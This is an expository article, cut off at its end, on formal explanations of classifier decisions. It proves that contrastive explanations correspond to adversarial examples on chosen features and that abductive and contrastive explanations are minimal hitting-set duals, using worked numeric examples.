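# Contrastive explanations as adversarial examples, and explanations that hold within a set distance of the input

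## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and two kinds of explanation

A contrastive explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose change can alter the decision, with no unneeded feature in the set. If a bank's program rejects a loan application, and changing only the applicant's income could have led to approval, then income is a contrastive explanation of the rejection. An adversarial example is an altered input, usually close to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different class. For some years, researchers trying to make decisions intelligible worked mostly apart from those using adversarial examples to study how easily decisions change. A contrastive explanation amounts to an adversarial example that alters only the chosen features, so programs that test a classifier's robustness can also compute explanations of its decisions.

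### Classifiers and distances

A classifier is a function κ that assigns each possible input one class from a finite list. An input x = (x1, …, xm) is a list of m values, one for each feature. A feature can be a category (first-time applicant or not) or a number, such as the brightness of a pixel. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v is the input that needs explaining and c = κ(v) is the class the classifier gives it.

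Suppose a classifier has four real-valued features, x1 to x4. It computes the score 4x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4 − 5 and gives class 1 when the score is above 0, and class 0 otherwise. At the input v = (1,1,1,1) the score is 5, so the class is 1.

Deciding which inputs are "near" v requires a measure of distance, usually an ℓp norm. For finite p ≥ 1, the distance ‖x − v‖p is (Σ|xi − vi|^p)^(1/p); the cases p = 0 and p = ∞ are defined separately. The table compares v with the point x = (−2,1,1,5), which differs from v by −3 in the first feature and by 4 in the last.

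| Norm | What it measures | Distance from (1,1,1,1) to (−2,1,1,5) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (Hamming) | number of features that differ | 2 |
| ℓ1 (Manhattan) | sum of the absolute differences | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ (Chebyshev) | largest single difference | 4 |

The ℓp-ball of radius ε around v contains every input whose distance from v is at most ε. The point in the table is inside the ℓ∞-ball of radius 4 but outside the ℓ1- and ℓ2-balls of the same radius. The point's score is −3, so its class is 0.

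### Adversarial examples, attacks and verifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that neural networks misclassified images altered so slightly that people could hardly see the change. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

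Proofs need a definition without words like "slightly". Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call x an adversarial example for the instance (v, c) when

‖x − v‖p ≤ ε and κ(x) ≠ c.

If the ball contains no such point, the classifier is locally robust at v. This definition ignores the input's true label, which departs from common usage. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, describes an adversarial example as a small perturbation of a natural input that makes the network give the wrong output. Under the formal definition, a change that corrects a mistake also counts. If a network classifies a handwritten 7 as a 1, a nearby image that it classifies as a 7 is an adversarial example. This is convenient for explanation, since people want reasons for wrong decisions at least as much as for right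 ones.

An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples but is not guaranteed to find one when one exists. Anyone can check an example it does find by running the classifier on it. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would make a network output a chosen class. Finding that change exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the chosen class, and varied the weight. This method would give the exact answer if the error were a convex function (one with a single valley), but for neural networks it gives only an approximation.

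A verifier can also prove that no adversarial example exists within a set distance of the input. In the four-feature classifier, let every feature move by at most 0.4, which gives the ℓ∞-ball of radius 0.4. The weights add up to 10, so the score can fall by at most 10 × 0.4 = 4, from 5 to 1. This proves that every point in the ball has class 1. An attack could try a million points in the ball without finding one of class 0, but that would not rule out class 0 at the points it hadn't tried.

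The arithmetic is harder for neural networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes the usual procedure, branch and bound. The verifier first searches quickly for an adversarial example. If the search fails, it computes a lower bound, over the whole ball, on the gap between the network's score for class c and its score for any other class. A positive bound proves robustness. A bound of zero or less is inconclusive, because the true minimum gap may still be positive, so the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each half. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output max(0, z). A typical split assumes z ≥ 0 for one such unit in one half and z < 0 in the other, which makes that unit linear in both. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially, and practical verifiers stop at a time limit.

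A verifier can therefore return a proof that there is no adversarial example, an adversarial example, or no answer. A complete verifier always returns a proof or an adversarial example if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier may fail to certify inputs that are robust, which *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) attributes to loose approximations. A robustness query is the question of whether there is an adversarial example within ε when certain features are fixed at their values in v and the others are free to change.

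The rules of the annual competition for these tools reflect the difference between proving that no counterexample exists and finding one. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gained nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong result. When tools disagreed, the burden of proof fell on the tool that reported a violation, since it only had to produce the input that caused it. Checking that input can still give different results in different software if it lies very close to the boundary between classes, because computers round numbers. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, so "proved" usually means proved for the network as a mathematical function.

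### "Why this class?" and "why not another?"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications to review what social scientists have learned about the explanations people want. The first finding it presents is that people ask why one event happened rather than another. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain both. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, have no foil and are only about the fact.

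Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, applied the contrastive question to classifiers. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts whether a user will read or skip a text, and it predicts "reads" for a short text on a new thread by a known author. It doesn't predict "skips" because the text is short. If the text were long and everything else stayed the same, the prediction would be "skips". In their basic definition, the foil is any class other than the predicted class c. This is a definite alternative when there are two classes, but a vaguer one when there are ten. Miller reports Lipton's argument that explaining "P rather than not-P" would require giving all the causes of P. The formal definition requires only one set of features whose change makes some other class possible.

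The question "why this class?" also has a formal counterpart. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) looked for a smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to the decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached an equivalent notion through abduction, which means inferring hypotheses that account for an observation. They applied it to any model that can be written as a set of constraints, including neural networks. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the field to these two teams, who worked independently.

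An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a set X of features that guarantees class c when they are fixed, whatever the free features do:

for all x: if xi = vi for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a set Y of features that allows at least one change of class when they are free and all the others are fixed:

there exists x: xi = vi for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

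AXps and CXps must also be subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed without breaking the condition. A set that meets the condition but may contain unneeded features is a weak AXp or a weak CXp. Subset-minimality is less strict than minimum size, which requires that no qualifying set have fewer features.

A classifier from Shih and colleagues shows the difference. It admits students to a university when their probability of admission, based on four yes-or-no features (work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, good grades), is at least 0.5. An applicant with all four has a probability of 0.997. If work experience and good grades are fixed, the probability stays at or above 0.906 for any values of the other two features. Neither feature is enough alone, so the pair is an AXp. The set of work experience, first application and entrance exam is also an AXp, because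 fixing all three keeps the probability at or above 0.564, and dropping any one of them lets the decision change. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the pair is minimum-size. The pair is also a CXp, an answer to "why not rejected?", because no single feature can reverse the decision, but an applicant who lacks both work experience and good grades has a probability of only 0.006.

### Adding a distance limit

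The definitions give a much less useful result for the four-feature classifier, whose features can take any real value. If only x1 is free and the rest stay at 1, the score is 4x1 + 1, which is no longer above 0 once x1 falls to −0.25. For x2 the class changes at −2/3, for x3 at −1.5 and for x4 at −4. Each feature can therefore change the class on its own, so each is a CXp by itself, and the only AXp is {1,2,3,4}, which fixes every feature.

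This amounts to saying that the class is 1 because the input was exactly (1,1,1,1). The same is true of any linear classifier with non-zero weights and unbounded features, at every input, so the explanation gives no information about this particular decision. It gives x4, whose weight is 1, the same importance as x1, whose weight is 4. It also counts changes that may never occur. If x4 were a number of years in work, for example, −4 would be meaningless. Miller reports that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and tend to pick out one or two. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) similarly argue that explanations which allow unbounded changes may be too coarse to be useful.

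One remedy is to rule out impossible inputs by explicit constraints, but then somebody has to know the constraints and write them down. A distance limit needs only a norm and a number. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, added the ball to both conditions. A set X is a distance-restricted AXp when it is subset-minimal and

for all x: if xi = vi for every i in X and ‖x − v‖p ≤ ε, then κ(x) = c,

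and Y is a distance-restricted CXp when it is subset-minimal and

there exists x: xi = vi for every i outside Y, ‖x − v‖p ≤ ε, and κ(x) ≠ c.

The unrestricted definitions are a special case of the distance-restricted ones. An ℓ0-ball whose radius is the number of features contains every input, so the distance condition excludes nothing.

Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the gain with three real-valued features and a classifier that gives class 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3. At (1,1,1), with no distance limit, the only AXp is again the whole input. Within an ℓ1 distance of 1, it shrinks to {1}, because with x1 fixed at 1, x2 + x3 can reach at most 3, and the class changes only above 4. In the four-feature classifier, an ℓ∞ radius of 2 already has some effect. Changing feature 4 alone can then lower the score only from 5 to 3, so fixing features 1, 2 and 3 guarantees class 1, and {1,2,3}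 is an AXp.

The shorter explanation has a weaker guarantee, which covers only changes within the chosen distance ε. With the first three features fixed, x4 = −4 still gives class 0, but the restricted AXp does not cover that point because it lies outside the ball.

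## Proof that a contrastive explanation is an adversarial example on chosen features

The definition of a weak distance-restricted CXp differs from that of an adversarial example only in also requiring the point to agree with v on every feature outside a chosen set Y. The proof connecting the two is a few lines long, although several published versions add a false claim about distance.

### The proof in both directions

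For any input x, let D(x) be the set of features on which x differs from v. Choose an instance (v, c), a norm and a radius ε. Then:

1. If x is an adversarial example, D(x) is a weak CXp within ε.
2. If Y is a weak CXp within ε, there is an adversarial example y with D(y) ⊆ Y, so y changes only features in Y.

To prove claim 1, let x be an adversarial example. Then x lies in the ball and its class is not c. It also agrees with v on every feature outside D(x), because D(x) contains all the features on which x and v differ. These are the three conditions a point must meet to make D(x) a weak CXp.

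To prove claim 2, take a weak CXp Y. By definition, some point y in the ball agrees with v outside Y and has a class other than c. This point is an adversarial example because it is in the ball and has a different class. Since y agrees with v outside Y, D(y) ⊆ Y.

The proof doesn't depend on the classifier or the norm, so it holds equally for a neural network, a decision tree or a lookup table. If the ball contains no adversarial example, there is no weak CXp, as with the four-feature classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

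Claim 2 has ⊆ rather than = because a weak CXp may contain features that y does not change. For a CXp, the two sets are equal. Suppose Y is a CXp and y is an adversarial example with D(y) ⊆ Y. By claim 1, D(y) is a weak CXp, and no proper subset of Y is one, so D(y) = Y and y changes every feature in Y. Therefore, the CXps within ε are exactly the sets D(x), where x is an adversarial example, that have no proper subset of the same form.

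The set of features changed by a randomly picked adversarial example often includes some that did not need to change. For example, the point (−2,1,1,5) from the table of distances gives the weak CXp {1,4} at an ℓ∞ radius of 4. But raising x4 from 1 to 5 increased the score by 4, which worked against the change of class. With x4 back at 1, the score is −7, so {1} is a CXp. An attack that alters every pixel of an image slightly is an extreme case, since claim 1 then gives only the set of all pixels. A useful explanation requires finding which of those changes were unnecessary.

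In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the term "constrained adversarial example" for an adversarial example that must satisfy an extra condition. Here the condition is that the features outside Y keep their values. A single robustness query with those features fixed therefore determines whether Y is a weak CXp, provided the verifier gives an answer.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva made the first formal link between explanations and adversarial examples in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), but it was less direct. They studied explanations that hold across the whole input space and are not tied to a particular instance. Instead of CXps, they used "counterexamples", which are subset-minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a different class for every input with those values. To get an adversarial example for v, they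 took the counterexample closest to v and filled in the remaining features from v. This requires a list of all the counterexamples, or at least a way to find the closest one. Their approach also had no distance for explanations of a single instance, which Huang and Marques-Silva added by putting the ball into the definitions.

### A mistake in the published version

Proposition 3 of Izza and colleagues states the equivalence in a different form. It starts with any point x in the ball, whether or not x is an adversarial example, and lets D be the set of features on which x differs from v. Its first part is claim 1. Its second part is:

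if D is a weak CXp within ε, then there is an adversarial example y with ‖y − v‖p ≤ ‖x − v‖p.

This proposition is false. It is stronger than claim 2 in one respect, because it requires y to be at least as near to v as x is. In the four-feature classifier, use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 1. Lowering x1 and x2 from 1 to 0 reduces the score by 4 + 3 = 7, from 5 to −2, so {1,2} is a weak CXp. Now let x = (0.9, 0.9, 1, 1), which changes exactly those two features and is at distance 0.1 from v. The proposition implies that there is an adversarial example within 0.1 of v. But lowering all four features by 0.1 only reduces the score to 4, so every point within 0.1 of v has class 1.

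The proposition also fails for Huang and Marques-Silva's three-feature classifier (class 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3), which Izza and colleagues use as their example. At (1,1,1), with the ℓ1 norm and ε = 1, feature 1 is a weak CXp because setting x1 to 0 changes the class. The point x = (1.1, 1, 1) is at distance 0.1 from (1,1,1). Within 0.1 of (1,1,1), 4x1 is at least 3.6 and x2 + x3 is at most 2.1, so the class stays the same.

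The last step of the proof sketch is wrong. The definition of a weak CXp provides a point y within ε of v. The sketch adds that y is no further from v than x is, but the definition uses x only to determine which features are in D. If the bound were true, we could move x arbitrarily close to v without changing D, so there would be adversarial examples within every positive distance of v. No classifier with real-valued features could then be locally robust at any radius around an input that had a weak CXp at some larger radius.

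The bound does hold in two cases. If x lies exactly at distance ε, the bound only requires y to be in the ball, which is already known. Under the ℓ0 norm, the distance of x is the number of features in D, and y changes no features outside D, so y cannot be farther away than x. Under the other norms, distance also depends on how far each feature moves, and D does not contain that information.

The mistake first appeared in Huang and Marques-Silva's 2023 paper, with the same proof sketch. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) repeat the proposition in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, but in the sentence before it they correctly write that a weak CXp implies an adversarial example consistent with it. Replacing the bound with ‖y − v‖p ≤ ε and D(y) ⊆ D, as in claim 2, corrects the proposition. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithms in these papers, which test the definition directly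 by searching for adversarial examples within ε while some features are fixed. But someone who read the proposition as a statement about robustness would expect the four-feature classifier to change class within 0.1 of v, when the nearest change is at 0.5.

### When distance is the number of changed features

Without a distance limit, the equivalence implies that the number of features in a minimum-size CXp equals the smallest ℓ0 distance from v to any input whose class is not c.

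Claim 1 gives k ≤ d, because an input x at ℓ0 distance d whose class is not c changes d features, and those features form a weak CXp. Claim 2 gives d ≤ k, because for a CXp Y with k features, some input with a different class changes only features in Y, so its ℓ0 distance is at most k.

The minimum-size CXps are also exactly the sets D(x) for the nearest inputs x of another class under ℓ0. If x is one of these nearest inputs, then D(x) has k features and is a minimum-size CXp. Conversely, an input of another class that differs from the explained input only in features of a minimum-size CXp must differ in all k of them, so it is one of the nearest.

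In the university admissions classifier described earlier, work experience and good grades form a minimum-size CXp, so the nearest rejected applicant under ℓ0 differs in two answers.

Izza and Marques-Silva's 2023 paper states a slightly too strong version of this result, that a set Y is a weak CXp if and only if there is an adversarial example at an ℓ0 distance equal to the size of Y. An adversarial example at distance 1 shows that some single feature is a weak CXp, but not necessarily the feature in Y. One of the paper's own classifiers has two features. When x1 ≤ 1, its output depends only on x1, and is class 1 only if x1 is at least about 0.695. At the input (0,1), which has class 0, raising x1 to 0.7 changes the class, so there is an adversarial example at ℓ0 distance 1. The set {2} also has one feature, but it is not a weak CXp, because changing x2 has no effect while x1 stays at 0.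 The statement would be correct if it were about whether some weak CXp with at most a given number of features exists.

The two minimum problems are the same, so results about the difficulty of one apply to the other. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that a minimum-size contrastive explanation can be found in polynomial time for a decision tree, but that finding one for a neural network is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly). It is therefore also NP-hard to find the fewest pixels an attacker must alter to change a network's decision, if each pixel may take any value in its range.

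### Three meanings of "minimal"

Researchers in both fields look for minimal changes, but by "minimal" they may mean the least distance, the fewest features changed, or a set of changed features from which none can be dropped. For the four-feature classifier, the minimal change differs under each definition.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, lowering a set of features by an amount t reduces the score by t times the sum of their weights. The score has to fall by 5. This gives the shortest distance at which each set can change the class:

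| Features free to change | Sum of weights | Nearest change of class (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 10 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 |

The nearest input of class 0 is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which changes every feature. At ε = 1, changing two features, such as 1 and 2, is enough, but they have to move further. In general, allowing only some of the features to change can never bring the nearest input of another class closer, because every input that can still be reached could be reached before.

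At a radius of 1.25, a CXp can need all its features without being the smallest CXp. Changing feature 1 alone can change the class, so {1} is a minimum-size CXp. The set {2,4} is also a CXp, because lowering both features by 1.25 brings the score to exactly 0, and neither feature can do this alone.

Much of the work on adversarial examples uses "minimal" to mean closest to the original input. The 2019 paper that first linked them formally to explanations defined an adversarial example as the closest input with a different class, with no set radius. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) similarly claims that adversarial examples are equivalent to counterfactual explanations, which describe an altered input that would have received another decision. It says both involve searching for an input as close as possible to the original that the network puts in a chosen class. This equivalence concerns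 points, and it doesn't imply that the nearest point gives a short list of features.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats a CXp as a special kind of counterfactual explanation in which every change is necessary, so no feature can be dropped. Suppose reversing either of two facts about an input would change the decision, and so would reversing both. The pair is then a counterfactual explanation but not a CXp, because either change alone is enough. When an explanation has only one fact, the two notions are the same.

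Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe CXps as closely related to adversarial examples under ℓ0, provided that the target is a subset-minimal set rather than a minimum-size one. Without this condition, a search for the smallest ℓ0 distance would find {1} in the example above and miss {2,4}, which is more useful to someone who cannot change feature 1.

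With least distance, a nearest point may not exist even when a change of class is possible. The other two senses avoid this problem because a classifier has finitely many features, so a smallest set always exists when the class can change. If the four-feature classifier gave class 0 only to scores strictly below 0, every ℓ∞ ball of radius above 0.5 would contain an adversarial example, but the ball of radius 0.5 would not.

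### A set of features or a new input

A contrastive explanation (CXp) lists the features that have to change but not their new values. "Income" could be the CXp for a rejected loan application even if approval required ten times the applicant's salary, as long as that salary is within the permitted distance. An adversarial example gives the new values but doesn't show which changes were necessary.

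The missing values can matter a great deal, because a CXp needs only one point that changes the class. For {1,2} in the four-feature classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 1, x1 and x2 can each take any value from 0 to 2. The class changes only in a small triangle near (0,0), which covers 1/24 of the square of possible values, or about 4%. Somebody who learned only that features 1 and 2 were responsible, and altered them at random within that square, would almost always get the same decision. Bassan and colleagues also consider a probabilistic version, which requires the class to change with at least a chosen probability when the free features take random values. If those values are uniformly random in this square, {1,2} passes only when the required probability is 1/24 or less.

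*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares CXps with a stricter philosophical notion of a counterfactual, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which all the closest possible worlds count. It measures closeness by the number of changed features. By the ℓ0 result, the closest inputs of another class are then all those reached by changing the features in a minimum-size CXp to values that change the class. There can be infinitely many such inputs. In the four-feature classifier with no distance limit, setting x1 to −0.25 or to −1,000 changes the class, and both inputs are at ℓ0 distance 1.

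Their alternative, a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, specifies new values for some features, keeps some others unchanged, and guarantees a different class whatever values the rest take. In one of their examples, a classifier with three yes-or-no features gives class 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, or when x3 is 1. The input (1,0,0) has class 0. Its CXps are {2} and {3}, because changing either x2 or x3 to 1 gives class 1. The CXps don't show that setting x3 to 1 guarantees class 1 whatever values the other features take, while setting x2 to 1 guarantees it only if x1 stays at 1.

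To find this kind of guarantee, Ignatiev and colleagues start from a CXp and an input that changes the class, then compute an AXp for that new input. For (1,1,0), the AXp is {1,2}. Feature 2 has a new value and feature 1 has its old one, so the result is "change x2 to 1 and keep x1 at 1". Combining a CXp with an adversarial example in this way gives more information than either alone, but it requires computing another explanation.

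### Any other class or a named one

With more than two classes, "why not another class?" can be much easier to answer than "why not this particular class?". In their 2020 paper on "why?" and "why not?" explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues call a CXp basic if it allows a change to any other class, and targeted if it allows a change to a named class t. The equivalence with adversarial examples holds for both. If κ(x) = t replaces κ(x) ≠ c in the two definitions, the same proof works, and a targeted CXp corresponds to an adversarial example that the classifier puts in class t. But the duality between CXps and AXps holds only for basic CXps.

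A set that allows a change to t also allows a change to some other class, but it may contain features that only t requires. Suppose the four-feature classifier gave a third class, class 2, to scores below −3, with ε still 1 under ℓ∞. Freeing features 1 and 2 can lower the score to −2, enough to leave class 1 but not to reach class 2. Freeing feature 3 as well can lower it to −4. So {1,2,3} is a CXp for class 2 but not a basic CXp, because leaving class 1 doesn't require feature 3.

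The distinction matters in practice when some mistakes are worse than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a Stop sign. The nearest other class is "No Passing", a fairly harmless mistake, while reading the sign as a 60 km/h limit could be catastrophic. An untargeted analysis is likely to find the features involved in the first mistake and show little about the second.

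Their method selects the features to which the choice between Stop and 60 km/h is most sensitive. It then tries to prove that the network's score for Stop stays above its score for 60 km/h when those features change by up to ε and all others stay fixed. A successful proof shows that the selected set is not a weak CXp for the class 60 km/h within ε. It doesn't show that the network will still output Stop, because the condition compares only two classes and "No Passing" could have the highest score. Wang and colleagues offer an optional condition that 60 km/h must score highest among the alternatives to Stop, which would also rule out every other class, but they did not use it in their evaluation.

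## Proof that a sufficient set of features blocks every adversarial example

Suppose that fixing a set X of features guarantees class c throughout the ball. Then every adversarial example changes at least one feature in X, because one that left X unchanged would contradict the guarantee. Conversely, if every adversarial example changes at least one feature in X, then fixing X excludes them all, so every remaining point in the ball has class c.

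A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any of its elements would leave it with no element in common with at least one of those sets. The abductive explanations (AXps) of an instance are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations (CXps), and vice versa. Researchers call this relation minimal hitting set duality.

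### Proof of the duality

Choose an instance (v, c), a norm and a radius ε. Let F be the set of all features and X any subset of F. Fixing the features in X leaves those in F \ X free.

X is a weak AXp when every point in the ball that agrees with v on X has class c. F \ X is a weak CXp when some point in the ball that agrees with v on X has another class. Exactly one of these conditions is true, so:

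X is a weak AXp if and only if F \ X is not a weak CXp.

Freeing more features keeps every point that was already available, so any set that contains a weak CXp is also a weak CXp. Conversely, every weak CXp contains a CXp, which we can find by dropping unneeded features one at a time. Therefore, F \ X is a weak CXp exactly when it contains a CXp.

Therefore, X is a weak AXp exactly when no CXp lies entirely outside X, that is, when X shares a feature with every CXp. This means the weak AXps are the hitting sets of the CXps. The AXps are the subset-minimal weak AXps, so they are the minimal hitting sets.

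The reverse argument is similar. Fixing more features can only remove points, so any set that contains a weak AXp is also a weak AXp. Every weak AXp contains an AXp. A set Y is a weak CXp exactly when F \ Y is not a weak AXp, which means that F \ Y contains no AXp and Y shares a feature with every AXp. The CXps are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

### The duality in the four-feature classifier

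For example, the score 4x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4 − 5 equals 5 at v = (1,1,1,1). With the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 1, each free feature can fall from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by that feature's weight. The class changes once the score reaches 0.

| Fixed features | Free features | Lowest score in the ball | Class 1 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | yes |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | yes |
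| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 | no |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 5 − 5 = 0 | no |
| 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | no |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 5 − 7 = −2 | no |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | yes |

The free features in the "no" rows are the CXps: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3}. There are no others, because no single feature has a weight of 5 and every set of three features contains one of these pairs.

The AXps follow from the CXps without more arithmetic. A hitting set that contains feature 1 hits three of the four CXps and needs only feature 2 or 3 to hit the fourth, {2,3}, which gives {1,2} and {1,3}. A hitting set without feature 1 must contain features 2, 3 and 4 to hit the other three CXps, which gives {2,3,4}. These three sets are the fixed features in the "yes" rows.

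We can also recover the four CXps from the AXps {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3,4}. To share a feature with every AXp, a set that contains feature 1 also needs one of features 2, 3 and 4, and a set without feature 1 needs both 2 and 3. The minimal sets that do this are the CXps {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3}.

The sets {1,2} and {1,3} are on both lists without contradiction. For example, {1,2} is an AXp because moving features 3 and 4 cannot change the class, and a CXp because moving features 1 and 2 can.

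Huang and Marques-Silva describe a distance-restricted AXp as an irreducible sufficient reason for the classifier not to have an adversarial example. This makes AXps useful in security. Suppose an attacker can alter any feature by up to 1 unless the classifier's owner has protected it from tampering. Protecting features 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, is enough to block every adversarial example. Protecting 1 and 4 is not, because the attacker can still lower features 2 and 3 to 0.

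### What one list reveals about the other

Marques-Silva notes that a feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. If feature i is in an AXp, removing it leaves a set that shares no feature with some CXp, and that CXp must contain i. The same argument works with AXps and CXps swapped. A feature that appears in no CXp is therefore never needed to answer "why this class?"

A single feature is a CXp exactly when it belongs to every AXp. Without a distance limit, each feature of the four-feature classifier is a CXp by itself, so the only AXp is the whole input. In the example with three yes-or-no features from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, the CXps are {2} and {3}, so the only AXp is {2,3}.

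Even a few adversarial examples can set a minimum size for an AXp. If two adversarial examples change no feature in common, every AXp has at least two features, because it must include one from each set of changes. The CXps {1,4} and {2,3} are one such pair of changes for the four-feature classifier at ε = 1. An attack can find such examples without a verifier, but it cannot prove that a set of features is an AXp.

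An input can have far more explanations of one kind than of the other. For example, suppose 20 yes-or-no features are arranged in ten pairs, and a classifier changes its decision whenever both features of some pair change. There are ten CXps, one for each pair. An AXp must contain one feature from every pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 AXps. Programs that enumerate explanations rely on the duality, but it does not guarantee that the full list is short enough to be useful.

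The duality can also expose omissions in a list of explanations. The decision tree that Ignatiev and colleagues used as an example in 2020 predicts "skips" for any long text, and for a short text on a follow-up thread by an unknown author. Otherwise it predicts "reads". For a short text on a new thread by a known author, they give {length, thread} as the only AXp. They omit {length, author}, which is also an AXp because the tree predicts "reads" for any short text by a known author. If {length, thread} were the only AXp, the thread alone would be a CXp, but moving the text to a follow-up thread leaves the prediction at "reads". The CXps are {length} and {author, thread}, and their minimal hitting sets are the two AXps, {length, thread} and {length, author}.

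### The empty explanation

When the ball contains no adversarial example, there is no CXp, and the only AXp is the empty set. Izza and colleagues point out that the duality still holds. The empty set is a minimal hitting set of the CXps because there are no CXps to hit. In the other direction, no set can share an element with the empty set, so the AXps have no hitting set and there are no CXps.

For the four-feature classifier, the AXp is empty at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, meaning that class 1 is guaranteed even if no feature is fixed. An empty AXp is different from having no AXp, which is impossible because fixing every feature leaves only v and so always guarantees class c.

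An empty explanation proves local robustness but does not show which features matter. At a radius of 0.4, for example, the four-feature classifier has the same empty explanation as a classifier that assigns class 1 to every input.

At the opposite extreme, the smallest sufficient set can include every feature. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) explains decisions about whether a text is positive or negative. It treats each word as a feature and lets the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, move within a small ball. For one ten-word film review, the smallest explanation at ε = 0.1 was already the whole review. By the duality, moving any one of the ten words' embeddings within its ball could change the decision.

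### Stricter guarantees and named classes

The proof requires the AXp and CXp conditions to be exact opposites. If a program tests a stricter condition than the one for a weak AXp, a set that fails the test may still be a weak AXp, so the features outside it need not be a weak CXp.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives an instance of this problem in neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each use only some of the features. One of its methods checks the networks separately, so a free feature that two networks share may take a different value in each. Suppose two networks output x + 0.5 and 0.5 − x, where x is free to vary between −1 and 1. The true total is always 1. Checked separately, each output can fall to −0.5, for a total of −1, which no real input gives. A set of features that passes this check does guarantee the class, but a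 set that fails may also guarantee it. To find contrastive explanations, the paper therefore requires a direct query on the original model instead of this method.

An incomplete verifier causes the same difficulty when it stops without an answer, because its failure to certify X does not show whether X is a weak AXp or F \ X is a weak CXp.

The duality with AXps holds only for basic CXps. For targeted CXps, which allow a change to a named class t, the minimal hitting sets are the subset-minimal sets of features that rule out class t when fixed. These sets need not guarantee class c. The proof is the same, with "has class c" replaced by "does not have class t" throughout.

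For example, suppose again that the four-feature classifier gives a third class, class 2, to scores below −3. The score has to fall by more than 8 to reach class 2. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the only CXp for class 2 is therefore {1,2,3}, whose weights add up to 9. Its minimal hitting sets are {1}, {2} and {3}. Fixing feature 3 alone keeps the score at −3 or above, which rules out class 2 but not class 0. Someone who only needs to prevent one dangerous mistake may therefore need to fix fewer features than an AXp contains.

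### The 2019 theorem, which has no particular input

Ignatiev and colleagues proved an earlier duality in their 2019 paper on explanations and adversarial examples. They defined an absolute explanation of class c as a subset-minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values has class c. A counterexample to c is a subset-minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values has a class other than c. Two such sets "break" each other if they contain different values for the same feature. The duality is that every absolute explanation of a class breaks every counterexample to it.

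If an explanation and a counterexample did not break each other, some input would match both. The classifier would have to assign that input class c because it matches the explanation, and a different class because it matches the counterexample. This is impossible, since a classifier assigns each input only one class.

Their running example is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. The prediction "wait" has two absolute explanations:

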